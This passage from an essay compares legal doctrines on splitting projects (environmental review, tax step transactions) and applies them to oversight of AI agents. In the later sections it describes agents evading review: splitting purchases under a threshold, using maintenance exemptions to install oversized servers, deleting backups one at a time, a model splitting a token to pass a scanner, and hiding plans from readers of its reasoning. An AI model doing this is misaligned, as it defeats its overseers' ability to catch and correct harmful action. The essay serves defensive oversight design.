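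No customer used only the Northeast Project, either. Gas enters the eastern leg at one end, passes through every new section, and leaves beyond the other end. The contracts divided the capacity of the whole line, and "Northeast Project capacity" was only a label for the latest increase.

The company's figures also showed that the projects depended on one another financially. The 300 Line Project added 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas) with 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Project added 636,000 with 40 miles, nearly six times as much per mile, because each new length of pipe adds more capacity once others are in place. Tennessee Gas told FERC that the earlier, expensive project had made the later one cheap, and asked to combine their costs when setting prices. One customer of the earlier project had negotiated a price adjustment in case a cheaper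 extension followed. The court concluded that the Northeast Project's usefulness was not independent of the other projects.

FERC's only argument about end points was that one place to stop was no more logical than another. The court replied that, by that reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. FERC had relied on another 1987 case, in which the court accepted a rather arbitrary end point for the widening of some sixteen miles of Interstate 270 outside Washington. But drivers join and leave a city highway all along its length, and 45% of the traffic on that road neither started nor finished at the Washington Beltway, the supposedly natural end. Every road in a network also makes the others more useful, and if that were enough to make them one project, no agency could ever review a road on its own. The pipeline's eastern leg has no branches, so FERC could not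 make the same argument for it.

The judges put most weight on timing. Tennessee Gas applied for the Northeast Project while it was still building the 300 Line Project, and FERC's review of the Northeast Project overlapped for six months with each of the other two reviews. The company said it had not known at the outset that it would rebuild the entire leg. The court accepted that this might be true, but considered it more important that FERC could see the connection by the time it reviewed the Northeast Project. Steps can therefore become one project partway through without anyone having planned it, and much of an agent's work develops in the same way.

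The court said that if the 300 Line Project had been in service for a decade before the later upgrades, the timing would have favored treating the upgrades as separate projects. The pipes would be just as physically dependent on each other, but the delay would show that the owner had been content to run the line with the first upgrade alone, which is good evidence of independent utility. A developer who can wait may therefore escape the test.

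All three judges agreed that FERC had to reconsider, but they did not all favor the same grounds. Judge Brown would have relied only on FERC's failure to add up the effects of the four projects, and was wary of the "murky waters" of deciding after the fact that someone had divided a single project. Judge Silberman joined the main opinion because of its emphasis on timing, but thought Brown had a good point.

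### California: consequences and baby steps

Under the leading test in California's own environmental law, courts look at what will follow the first step. In the Supreme Court of California's *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988), the university had bought a 354,000-square-foot building in a San Francisco neighbourhood and planned to move pharmacy research there, including work with toxic chemicals, carcinogens and radioactive substances. Its impact report covered only the 100,000 square feet then available. The state's transport department had leased half the building until 1990, with an option to stay until 1995, and the report did not discuss the effects of using the remaining space after the tenants left.

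The court held that an impact report must analyse a future expansion or other action if that action is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project and is likely to change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. Otherwise the developer can leave the analysis to a later report.

The university argued that it had not formally approved any use for the remaining space, but the judges looked at what its officials had written. The draft report put the number of occupants at 460 until 1995 and 860 afterwards, and the chancellor had confirmed in a letter that at least 80% of the full building would go to units related mainly to biomedical research. The judges concluded that the expansion was plainly foreseeable and that it didn't matter which official had the authority to approve it. Waiting for formal approval would also defeat the purpose of the review, since a report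 written after the decision can only justify it. The court observed that the later a review begins, the more bureaucratic and financial momentum a project has.

The court also said that a developer need not analyse an idea that is only "a gleam in a planner's eye", and that a general account of the likely effects is enough where the details are still undecided.

Since then, courts have had less trouble with foreseeability than with the word "consequence". In *Banning Ranch Conservancy v. City of Newport Beach* (2012), the California Court of Appeal conceded that the earlier decisions are hard to reconcile and sorted them into groups. Developers may not have a project reviewed separately from later development if the project's purpose is to be a first step towards that development. One city, for example, had approved a road and sewers solely as a catalyst for further building. Two actions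 must also be reviewed together if one legally compels the other or presumes it in practice. A home improvement store and a road realignment needed a single review because the store could not legally open until the road was realigned. Separate reviews are acceptable when the projects have different proponents, serve different purposes, or can go ahead independently, as with a refinery upgrade and another company's pipeline to carry away the surplus hydrogen.

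The Newport Beach case fell between these groups. The city wanted to build a park, with an access road across the neighbouring Banning Ranch, where a developer was planning 1,375 homes, shops and a small resort. The developer agreed to let the road cross its land, and in return the city promised to build it to fit the route of the developer's planned four-lane road. The city also agreed to widen the highway and install a traffic signal, which required traffic of at least 3,200 vehicles a day. The park would generate 173 vehicle trips a day, and the city admitted that the park alone would never produce enough traffic to justify the signal.

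The California Court of Appeal found that the housing was imminent, not just foreseeable, and would change the access road considerably. Even so, the judges held that the housing was not a consequence of the park, so the city could review the park separately. The two projects had different proponents and purposes, and the city meant to build the park whether or not the homes went ahead. Its general plan also called for a road across Banning Ranch in any event. The judges added that the access road was "only a baby step" towards the housing.

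Some of these reasons are persuasive. The city later dropped the access road from its application to the state's coastal commission and proposed to use an existing car park, which suggests that the park didn't depend on the road. And as CEQA Developments points out, the housing was already getting a full impact report of its own, so nobody was escaping review. The size of the step is a much weaker reason. People divide a project by taking small steps, so a test that excuses small steps favours whoever divides most finely. The judges addressed this problem in a footnote. They wrote that at some tipping point the park would include so much of the work needed for the housing that the two would become one project, but they did not say where that point lies.

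Treating projects as separate if they "can" go ahead independently has a similar weakness, because almost any two steps can in theory. In the home improvement store case, another California court had argued that it matters more whether the developer will actually carry them out independently.

### England: a bridge with no road

In the English Court of Appeal case *R (Ashchurch RPC) v Tewksbury BC* (2023), the council was both the developer and the authority that gave permission. It planned a "garden town" of up to 10,195 homes, and the first phase required a new road bridge over a main railway line. The council won about £8.1 million from a time-limited government fund for such works by promising to use its best endeavours to build 826 homes. To meet the fund's deadline, it sought planning permission for the bridge alone. The contractors would finish the bridge, which local people called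 "the bridge to nowhere", then remove their temporary roads and leave it fenced off in a field.

The council's screening report treated the bridge as a separate project and concluded that it did not need an impact assessment. The planning committee approved the bridge. The local parish council sued, and the Court of Appeal cancelled the permission.

Much of the council's case was that it could not assess the effects of the homes, because nobody had applied to build them or settled where they would go. The court answered that this confused two questions. Officials have to ask "what is the project?" before they ask what its effects are, and a lack of detail makes only the second question harder. The bridge was clearly meant to serve a housing development, even though nobody had designed its street layout. The effects could also be roughly estimated, since the council's own transport consultants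 had modelled the traffic from a link road and 826 homes "for information".

The council's barrister also argued that a project can't be split up before it exists. The judges replied that if an unfinished plan didn't count, a developer could keep a large scheme secret and propose it in pieces, and officials would have no larger project on file to compare each piece with.

Nobody accused the council of doing this. The court accepted that it had not been trying to avoid an assessment and had good reasons for going ahead with the bridge first, because of the funding deadline and the long preparation needed for work over a railway. But the test is whether, on the facts, looking at the bridge alone would mean that officials examined the effects of a wider project piecemeal. The developer's intentions are irrelevant, which makes the test much easier to apply, since a court doesn't have to find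 out what anybody was thinking.

The judges also rejected the council's argument that the roads and houses would get their own assessments later. They relied on a Supreme Court decision that officials who wrongly skip an assessment at the proper stage can't correct the error by carrying one out later. A large project may need several assessments as its details emerge, but the later ones don't replace the first. By the time anyone assessed the houses, the bridge would already be standing, and deciding not to build them would mean that £8.1 million had been wasted.

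The planning officer's advice to the committee contained the plainest error. The officer counted the new homes among the "substantial public benefits" of the bridge, but when councillors raised the traffic those homes would bring, an official told them that it was irrelevant and that they could not consider it. The court called this irrational. If the bridge would open up the land for a tannery or a slaughterhouse, it said, nobody could call that a benefit without first weighing up the tannery or slaughterhouse. Reviewers can use the same reasoning to spot a divided plan. If the case for a step relies on the benefits of later steps, the harm from those later steps belongs in the same review.

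The judges did not rule that the bridge and the housing were one project, because in England the planning authority decides that. The council's legal mistake was that it had never considered the question. The judges sent the decision back, but clearly hinted that the two were one project.

### When linked projects are still separate

The Court of Appeal drew on the High Court's decision in *R (Wingfield) v Canterbury CC* (2019) for the factors that an English authority should consider. That case was about two adjoining sites in Kent, a former colliery with permission for up to 370 homes and farmland with permission for up to 250. In 2013 the owners at the time issued a joint brochure about developing both sites. They later sold them to different companies, which made separate applications. A local resident argued that the council should have assessed the two as a single project.

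The judge listed four factors, without claiming that the list was complete. Cedrec, a legal information service, explains each one. Common ownership means that the same person owns or promotes both sites. Simultaneous determination means that the same committee decides both applications on the same day, using reports that refer to each other. Functional interdependence means that one part could not function without the other. These three factors suggest a single project. The fourth is whether a development is justified on its own merits and would go ahead regardless. If so, it is probably a project in its own right. The later judgment about the bridge adds that the reverse may also hold, so a structure that nobody would build for its own sake is probably part of something larger.

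The resident lost. According to Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, the judge found that the sites were stand-alone projects that did not depend on each other. She also held that an authority need not consider whether two projects are really one unless the information before it raises the question. The result is easy to accept here, because each site had its own full assessment and both developers had studied the combined effects. The limit on the authority's duty is more worrying, because a developer skilled at splitting projects will avoid submitting anything that raises the question.

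Two projects can be closely linked and still count as separate. IEMA, a professional body for environmental assessors, reports that a construction firm called Larkfleet tried to have the permission for a relief road south of Grantham cancelled. The road would ease traffic in the town and also help another company build houses nearby, and Larkfleet argued that the road and the houses were one project. The challenge failed because there was a strong case for the road as part of a bypass, even if the houses were never built. Tewkesbury's bridge, by contrast, would have been useless without the homes planned there.

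The judges reached the opposite conclusion about two energy plants in Norfolk, as Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* describes. One plant was to produce gas and send it through an underground pipe to the other, which would burn it for heat and power. The judges held that the plants were a single project because they depended on each other to work, even though they stood about a kilometre apart.

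A developer can try to satisfy the stand-alone test by finding some minor use for each piece. Tewkesbury's planning officer had mentioned the temporary jobs that building the bridge would create, but the court dismissed these as too minor to justify the bridge by themselves. The American test guards against this by requiring "substantial" independent utility. In both countries, the separate purpose must be strong enough that somebody would take the step for that purpose alone.

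A road built ahead of other development also doesn't always fail the English test. Irwin Mitchell's *How does EIA screening interact with local plan transport infrastructure?* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in which a judge upheld permission for a new slip road at Canterbury, although the council expected a linked infrastructure project whose details were not yet final. Officials take an unfinished plan into account when they decide what the project is, but it doesn't determine their answer.

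Almost all these tests check for some kind of dependence between steps, so they work poorly when harmful steps don't depend on one another. An agent's forty purchases of $450 would probably count as forty separate projects, since each is worth making without the rest. The other weaknesses are more specific to each test.

| Test | Question to ask | Evidence needed | Case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
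| Connected actions | Does one step trigger another, need another, or depend on a larger action for its justification? | What each step requires in order to proceed, and the reasons given for it | Many similar steps that don't need one another |
| Independent utility, or standing alone | Would this step be worth taking if the others never followed? | Who would use the result by itself, and how the costs and prices of the steps are linked | A step with a minor use of its own that serves as a pretext |
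| Logical end points | Is there a reason for the step to start and stop where it does? | A map of the whole system, showing where people or goods enter and leave | A network such as city roads, where no end point is natural |
| Overlap in time | Were the steps under way or under review together? | Dates of applications, decisions and construction | A patient developer who waits years between pieces |
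| Foreseeable consequence | Will a later action probably follow from this one and change its scope or effects? | Letters, estimates and public statements, whether or not anyone has formally approved the plan | A plan that nobody has written down |
| First step | Is the purpose of this step to lead to later development? | The stated purpose, and how much of the later work the step does | A long series of very small steps |
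| Compelling or presuming another action | Does this step require the other, legally or in practice? | Permits, contracts and technical requirements | A step that makes the next one cheaper without requiring it |
| Common ownership | Does the same person own or promote the pieces? | Property and company records, joint publicity | One scheme divided among several companies |
| Functional interdependence | Would one piece fail to work without the other? | Engineering plans | Neighbouring projects that work separately but harm the same place |

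## Why courts often let divided projects through

In 2014 FERC lost in court because it had reviewed one pipeline upgrade in four pieces. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on where one project ends and another begins. That October, FERC won a case in which a company had announced an upgrade as a single project and then carried out most of it, measured by cost, under an exemption for maintenance.

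### A railway reviewed without its oil

The Uinta Basin in Utah has large oil reserves, and producers truck the oil out over mountain passes. Seven counties proposed an 88-mile railway to connect the basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, studied the railway's effects in an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not analyse either fully. It approved the railway in December 2021. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because it considered the drilling and refining foreseeable and thought the Board should have analysed them fully.

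In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight participating Supreme Court justices voted to reverse this, and five joined the main opinion. Much of that opinion is about how far judges should defer to an agency's choices. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law behind American impact statements, requires agencies to write a report but doesn't tell them what to decide. The majority concluded that judges should accept any reasonable choice about what the report covers, including whether it covers other projects. The agency only has to draw a "manageable line". Even if the report falls short, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think a fuller report might have led the agency to refuse.

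The majority also held that an agency need not study the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the one it is reviewing. The project's own effects can still count when they occur far away or years later, as when run-off harms fish many miles downstream. But if the railway leads an oil company to drill a new well, the well is a separate project. The Board may ignore the well's effects even if they are foreseeable, and even if nobody would have drilled the well without the railway. Lawyers call that last link "but for" causation. The test for connected actions is very similar, because it depends on whether one step could go ahead without another.

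The Board had no power over drilling or refining either. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, would have decided the case on that point alone. Railways have to carry any cargo that customers reasonably ask them to, so the Board could not have rejected this railway because it would carry oil, and it had no use for information it couldn't act on. On her view, an agency with wider powers has to examine more of a project's consequences. The majority's rule gives agencies more leeway, because it lets them leave separate projects out of their reviews for other reasons too.

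*Seven County* isn't a clear case of splitting, because the counties were not planning to drill and other people would make the decisions about wells and refineries. Still, everyone expected the railway to carry mainly oil. The Board estimated that the extra oil could add between 0.04% and 0.1% to the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the upper figure is roughly what Sweden emits. The Board justified its approval partly by the railway's economic benefits, most of which presumably depend on the oil. An English court applying the reasoning from the Tewkesbury bridge case would have wanted the same review to cover the harm from the oil.

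The majority left room for an exception where projects are "interrelated and close in time and place", such as a ski resort and housing built next door at the same time. The agency then decides whether the two are a single project within its authority, and judges must defer to that decision as well. *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that the example doesn't fit the exception. In the 1989 case the majority cited, the housing would have stood on private land under state and local control, outside the federal agency's authority. The post argues that the Court needed some exception to keep agencies from dividing projects at will, but that this one leaves lower courts about as uncertain as before.

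### Bigger compressors, installed as maintenance

In *Gas Transmission Northwest, L.L.C. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the Fifth Circuit applied the new approach to two pieces of work by the same company at the same sites. Gas Transmission Northwest (GTN) runs a pipeline that carries gas from western Canada to Washington, Oregon and California. In November 2019 it told investors about the GTN Xpress project, which would increase the pipeline's capacity partly by replacing old compressors with larger ones. Compressors raise the pressure of the gas so that the same pipe can carry more. Replacement and reliability work would account for more than three-quarters of the project's cost.

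Four months later, GTN notified FERC that it would replace the compressors at three stations under a maintenance rule. The rule lets a pipeline company replace worn-out equipment without a new application, as long as the replacement is on the same site and has "substantially equivalent" capacity. FERC generally exempts such work from environmental review because it has already reviewed the site and expects only minor repairs. The old compressors dated from the early 1970s, so they probably did need replacing. The new model was considerably more powerful, but GTN said it would install controls to limit the machines to the old output. FERC confirmed each replacement in a one-page report.

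The new compressors started work in October and November 2021. That October, GTN applied to expand capacity at the three stations, which involved lifting the limits it had placed on them. It put the cost of the expansion at $75.1 million, not counting the $251 million (77% of the combined total) it had already spent on the replacements. FERC wrote a full impact statement for the expansion but did not include the replacements. With one exception, it found no significant effects, because the new work would be inside or right beside existing stations.

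Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group, argued that the replacements and the expansion were connected actions, and that FERC had never explained what use the expansion would be without the new compressors. FERC essentially answered that it had dealt with the replacements under the maintenance rule. The Fifth Circuit accepted this as a manageable line because FERC was following its own long-standing policy. The court acknowledged that other courts, including the D.C. Circuit in 2014, had looked at whether projects depended on each other and overlapped in time. But it read *Seven County* as a warning against doing so once an agency has drawn a reasonable line. Riverkeeper also pointed out that FERC did not deny the two phases were interdependent. The judges replied, "True enough," but said a court could not reason from "but for" causation.

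This stretches *Seven County* a long way. The Supreme Court was worried about holding a railway agency responsible for what unrelated parties might build later. Here, one company had announced one plan for its own equipment, and FERC had authority over all of it. The case looks much more like the ski resort case than the oil wells case. The Fifth Circuit did mention the exception for closely related projects, but it deferred to FERC on that question too.

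The court's ruling on prices makes the result look stranger. GTN wanted FERC to presume in advance that it could spread the expansion's costs across all its customers. FERC refused, partly because the expansion would use some of the new compressors' power, and the court upheld the refusal. The judges noted that GTN had chosen a model that added about 6,000 horsepower, when one that added about 1,600 would have met virtually all the existing customers' needs, though they allowed that GTN might have a good explanation. The figures suggest that GTN chose the "maintenance" equipment with the expansion in mind, yet the same judges let FERC treat the two as separate in its environmental review.

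Washington and Oregon argued that the replacements had never qualified for the maintenance rule. The court refused to consider this, because the states should have challenged FERC's approval of the replacements directly. That would have been difficult, because when FERC gave its approval, nobody had yet applied for an expansion, and the new compressors were supposed to do only what the old ones did. By the time GTN applied to use their full power, it was too late to object to them in that proceeding.

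Dividing the project may have done little environmental damage, since the stations were already industrial sites. But the public did not get a review of alternatives, such as smaller compressors, before GTN had spent most of the money.

### The definition disappears

The Fifth Circuit assumed that FERC still had to consider connected actions, but only because nobody in the case had argued otherwise. By then, the federal regulations that defined the term were no longer in effect.

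The Council on Environmental Quality wrote its National Environmental Policy Act regulations under a 1977 order from President Carter, which told it to issue rules that other agencies must follow. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council then concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies, as its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. It withdrew all the regulations, including the federal definition of cumulative effects, through an interim rule in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final, without changes, on January 8, 2026.

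Each agency now follows its own procedures, and many have rewritten them. Some agencies had their own protections against segmentation. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) gives the example of the Federal Highway Administration, whose rules required projects to have logical end points and independent utility. It issued revised rules in July 2025.

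An office that didn't approve pipelines or highways used to define what counted as one project, and judges checked whether agencies had followed that definition. Now the agency that approves the project can both write the definition and apply it, and judges defer to the result.

### How agencies have done in court since

In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner reviewed the year's federal appeals under NEPA. Agencies won 71% of them overall, and 11 of the 12 (92%) decided after *Seven County*. By subtraction, they won 11 of the 19 (58%) decided earlier in the year. The numbers are small and the mix of cases differed, so the ruling may not explain the whole increase.

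Four of the 2025 appeals included a claim that an agency had left out connected actions, and the agency won every time. Two of these claims failed because FERC had no authority over the omitted action, which was a facility under state control in one case and a gas turbine linked to a pipeline under FERC review in the other. One of the four rulings came before *Seven County*, so agencies could win such cases before that decision.

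Courts have continued to let divided projects through in 2026. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, describe a Ninth Circuit decision that the Forest Service could review a mine without also reviewing a separate housing development. That appeals court has long been open to environmental challenges. In March, a trial court in Washington accepted a Forest Service review of a timber project even though the review left out nationwide carbon emissions.

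They also report that courts now apply the same deference to the shorter environmental assessments, and that one appeals court thinks it has "even greater force" there because these documents are meant to be concise. This is unfortunate, because segmentation is most likely to show up in these assessments, and judges will review them the least closely.

### A ban that covered only one law

California's main environmental review law, CEQA, still forbids piecemealing, but a 2025 decision there shows that the ban may not extend to other laws governing the same project. The state's Department of Water Resources wants to build a large water tunnel through the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta. A separate law, the Delta Reform Act, requires the department to certify that the tunnel is consistent with the official plan for the Delta. *Preliminary Geotechnical Work for Delta Project Not Subject to CEQA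 Piecemealing Prohibition*, an account of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the department began investigating the ground before making that certification. Opponents argued that the investigation was part of the tunnel project, so the department had to certify first.

The California Court of Appeal disagreed. An environmental report is supposed to inform officials before they approve a project, so it has to cover the whole project. But the department submits the certificate after approval, to confirm that an activity fits the plan, and the court saw no reason why that activity had to be the whole project. The court also gave great weight to the view of the Delta Stewardship Council, the state agency in charge of the plan, that the ground investigation alone did not need a certificate.

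The result is easier to defend than the one about the compressors, because the tunnel itself still needs a certificate and the department may need to investigate the ground before it can settle the design. But the case is a warning to anyone writing rules for AI agents. A company might forbid its agents to split purchases but not realize that its rules on deleting data treat every deletion separately.

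### The argument over deference

The Supreme Court majority defended its approach mainly by pointing to delay. It said opponents can use NEPA to hold up a project that complies with every other environmental law, and have done this to wind and solar farms as well as oil projects. It also said that agencies write ever longer reports because they fear being sued, that projects cost more, and that some never start. The Utah railway won approval in 2021, but construction still hadn't begun in 2025. Congress had already tried to speed up reviews in 2023 by limiting impact statements to 150 pages and two years.

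Dobkin (2025) makes a similar complaint in *NEPA Narrowed*, writing that lawsuits have gradually widened the reviews and made them slower and more expensive. Driggs, Thomas and Granier, in *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, also cite an Alaskan gold mine that started production 17 years late because of reviews and litigation. Two of the three represented a mining association in *Seven County*.

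A wide review can also require guesswork. The Board didn't know which refineries would take the Utah oil, so a detailed study of pollution around them would have rested on assumptions. This is a good argument for leaving out refineries a thousand miles away, but it is weak in the GTN case. FERC knew which compressors the expansion would use because GTN had already installed them.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a response to the ruling of the same name, law professor Glicksman (2025) objects that the majority gave no empirical support for its account of the delays caused by environmental reviews and ignored the damage those reviews have prevented. Agencies have often split up proposals themselves, and Glicksman thinks they will "almost certainly" try it again if judges defer to them on where one project ends and another begins. Congress imposed the duty to review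 environmental effects on every agency partly because it didn't trust agencies that promote development to take the environment seriously.

Legal Planet criticizes the majority's reasoning about causation. Accident law often holds people responsible for what others foreseeably do. For example, a landlord who refuses to fix a tenant's lock may have to pay for a later break-in. It is odd, then, to excuse an agency from even writing about consequences that are just as foreseeable. Kranz and Perls doubt the majority's assumption that another agency will review whatever this one leaves out, because Congress and the agencies may exempt more projects altogether. They also suggest that cutting reviews short could provoke more lawsuits, which would cause more delay.

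The complaint about delay is serious, and Glicksman's point about missing evidence doesn't refute it. But deference is too broad a remedy, because it leaves an agency as free to ignore an applicant's previous project as an unrelated company's oil well. A narrower rule could have excused agencies from studying what independent companies might do while still requiring them to review one applicant's linked steps together. Deference does at least protect agencies that choose to review more than they have to. Nothing in *Seven County* prevents FERC from reviewing a company's replacements and expansion together.

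### What this means for reviewing agents

The pipeline cases of 2014 and 2025 came out differently largely because the judges in 2014 examined for themselves whether the pieces belonged together, while those in 2025 asked only whether FERC's answer was reasonable. Almost any division can be made to look reasonable with a little effort. A company using AI agents must also choose whether its reviewers examine the divisions themselves or defer to someone else's answer. If the agent or the team waiting for the work decides which steps make up one task, a reviewer who accepts any plausible answer will miss many split plans.

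It also matters whether a reviewer has authority over the whole plan. If one model checks an agent's payments and another checks its emails, each can correctly treat the other half as outside its authority, as FERC did with the gas turbine. This should be easier to fix inside a company than in government. FERC can't give itself power over a state facility, but a company can let one reviewer refuse any step in the plan.

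The GTN case is most relevant to agents because of the exemption. Suppose an agent may replace any server with an equivalent one without asking. It installs servers three times the size, with a setting that limits them to the old capacity. A month later it asks to change the setting. The reviewer sees a small change that costs nothing, and approves it. The reviewer would have refused if the agent had asked for the larger servers at the start.

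It would help if the exemption depended on what the new equipment can do, whatever its current settings, so that oversized servers never qualify. When a request relies on earlier exempt steps, the reviewer could also count those steps' costs and effects, which FERC declined to do with the $251 million. Exemptions matter even more for agents than for pipelines, because most of what an agent does may fall under one, as it did in OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent.

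## Treating planned steps as one transaction: tax and securities law

Environmental courts mostly look at whether one piece of a project depends on another. American tax courts do too, but they also consider what people planned. Taxpayers can often use several lawful steps to reach a result that would incur more tax if they reached it directly. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court treats those steps as a single transaction and taxes them accordingly.

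### A company that lasted a few days

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had sold them and passed on the proceeds, she would have owed tax on a dividend, as Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* explains. She tried to use a rule that let companies reorganize without an immediate tax bill. On September 18, 1928, United Mortgage set up a new company, Averill. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to Gregory. Averill did no other business, and within days it dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, which she sold at once.

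The taxpayer in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) lost in the U.S. Supreme Court even though each step was lawful and the paperwork was in order. Creating a company only to pass shares along was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant to exempt. A judge in the appeals court had explained that matching the words of the statute was not enough, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, as a melody is more than its notes. Later tax judges have borrowed the image, including a dissenter who complained that the majority "has heard the notes but not the melody", in one of the later opinions listed on vLex's *Gregory v. Helvering*.

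### Three tests, from narrow to broad

Judges have never agreed on when to treat separate steps as one transaction. The U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987) describes three tests that courts have used.

The binding commitment test is the narrowest. A court joins two steps only if a binding commitment to take the second already existed when someone took the first. This makes tax planning predictable, since a judge can read the contracts and ignore what anyone intended. It is also easy to avoid, because people with a plan can leave the last step out of the contract. An earlier court, which the Tax Court quotes, said the doctrine "would be a dead letter" if it covered only steps that people were bound to take.

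Under the interdependence test, a court treats steps as one transaction if the legal arrangements made by one would have been pointless without the others. The test is similar to asking whether a section of road has independent utility.

The end result test is the broadest. A court joins the steps if they were prearranged parts of a single transaction that the parties actually intended when they took the first step. The test is hard to escape by clever drafting, but it makes the tax bill depend on a judge's later view of what the parties intended. The Tax Court considers the interdependence test a variation of this one, since a judge may have to work out what the parties hoped to achieve before deciding whether a step was pointless alone.

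### Two sales to McDonald's

The tests gave different results in *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982), a federal appeals case in the Seventh Circuit. Melvin Garb, Harold Stern and a partner owned McDonald's restaurants in several states and had fallen out with the company. McDonald's wanted to buy all the restaurants and, for accounting reasons, to pay in its own shares. The owners wanted cash. They compromised on a merger on April 1, 1973, in which the owners received 361,235 McDonald's shares. They could not yet sell the shares to the public, but they had a right to include them in a public sale planned for June. The share price then dropped from $60 to $52 in two weeks, so McDonald's postponed the sale. In October the group sold nearly all its shares at more than $71 each.

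If owners swap their company for shares in the buyer and stay invested, American law generally postpones their tax, and the buyer has to keep the old, lower tax value of what it bought. If they have really sold out, the buyer can use the price it paid, here about $29 million, and deduct more for depreciation. McDonald's therefore wanted the court to treat the merger and the later share sale as one transaction. The tax authority wanted them kept apart, with $566,403 in tax at stake. (The doctrine doesn't always favor the government.)

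No contract obliged the group to sell its shares, so the steps were separate under the binding commitment test. The Tax Court had treated them as separate even though it found the group fully determined to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed. Under the interdependence test, it asked whether the merger would have happened without a guarantee that the group could sell the shares, and answered "certainly no". It also had little doubt that every step was meant to cash the owners out, which satisfied the end result test. The judges said only that the facts met the spirit of the binding commitment test, if not the letter.

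Penrod involved the same buyer and almost the same form of merger. In May 1975 Jack Penrod and three relatives exchanged their sixteen Florida restaurants for McDonald's shares, and the following January they sold 90% of the shares. This time the tax authority wanted to treat the merger and the sale as one transaction, and it had some good evidence. Penrod had been planning a rival burger chain, Wuv's, since 1974, and he incorporated it the day after the merger. He would need money for the new chain, which gave him a possible reason to have planned the sale before the merger.

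The Tax Court nevertheless decided that the family had not intended to sell when they received the shares. McDonald's had proposed the deal, and Penrod had never asked for cash. He had calculated in his diary that he could open thirty Wuv's restaurants with $1.5 million of his own funds, and he arranged to borrow $2 million for the chain. A letter to the bank that October said he would sell some shares to pay debts and taxes but keep about $2 million worth as collateral. The share price then rose from about $44 in August to $58 in November, and relations with McDonald's soured.

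| Test | Garb and Stern, 1973 | The Penrods, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment: did they have to sell the shares? | No, so separate | No, so separate |
| Interdependence: was the merger pointless without the sale? | Yes, so one transaction | No, so separate |
| End result: did they plan from the start to end up with cash? | Yes, so one transaction | No, so separate |

These cases would have been hard to tell apart from the list of steps alone. In both mergers, the owners received shares they could not freely sell, negotiated a right to have McDonald's register the shares for public sale, and sold nearly all of them six to eight months later.

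Later Treasury regulations effectively overruled both decisions for mergers of this kind, but courts still use the tests elsewhere. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* summarizes a 2010 case in which a family company agreed to sell three parcels of land cheaply and claimed charitable deductions. The tax authority argued that the three sales were really one. The Tax Court disagreed, because the buyer could buy any one parcel without having to buy the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

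### An agent's plans as evidence

The end result test covers the agent's forty purchases of $450, which the environmental tests handle badly. If the agent had planned all forty from the start, they would be prearranged parts of one outcome, even though none depends on the others. The binding commitment test would be nearly useless for agents, because an agent is hardly ever obligated to anyone to make its next tool call.

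It may also be easier to prove that an agent had a plan than that a restaurant owner did. Many agents write out a plan before they start and reason in text as they work, and the action log can preserve this text with timestamps. The OpenAI model that split an access token in two to get past a scanner wrote down that it was doing this.

Written evidence varies a lot in quality, though. In Penrod, the family's lawyers had written an opinion stating that the shareholders had "no present intention" to sell. They wrote it to support the tax treatment the family wanted, so they would have included that statement whether or not it was true. The diary was better evidence because Penrod wrote it for his own use. An agent's note that it will keep each purchase under $500 to avoid review is likewise strong evidence of splitting. If the agent tells the reviewer that it plans no further purchases, that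 is weak evidence, like the lawyers' opinion. The absence of a written plan also proves little, particularly if the agent has learned that people read its reasoning.

Tests based on intention also miss harm that nobody planned. The agent that deleted twelve backups one by one may never have intended to delete them all, in which case the end result test would treat the deletions as separate. The English court in the Tewkesbury bridge case avoided this gap by treating the developer's intentions as irrelevant. A company could reasonably use evidence of a plan as one way to join steps, as long as it doesn't treat finding no plan as proof that the steps are separate.

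Tax cases also differ from agent oversight in timing, because judges review a sequence after it is finished. The Tax Court, for example, ruled in 1987 on the Penrods' 1975 merger. The delay is tolerable in tax because the government can send a bill years later, but a late ruling is much less useful when an agent has deleted a database. A written plan helps here too, because a reviewer who finds one at the first step can apply the end result test before the other steps happen.

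British courts use a different approach, named after *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). In that case the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, refused to look separately at the steps of a circular scheme that produced a loss only on paper. Later courts have explained Ramsay as a way of reading tax statutes. A judge works out what kind of transaction Parliament meant a provision to cover, then asks whether the facts, viewed realistically and as a whole, match that description. The same series of steps might count as one transaction under one provision and as several under another, because the approach has no separate tests for joining steps.

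### Dividing a sale of shares

A company that sells securities in the United States, such as shares or bonds, normally has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which involves publishing detailed information for investors. Some smaller or more private offerings are exempt, so a company could avoid registration by dividing one large offering into several exempt ones. To prevent this, the SEC treats the pieces as a single offering, an approach called integration that it first set out in 1933.

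By the 1960s the SEC had settled on five questions, according to the SEC's *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities by Improving Access to Capital* (2021):

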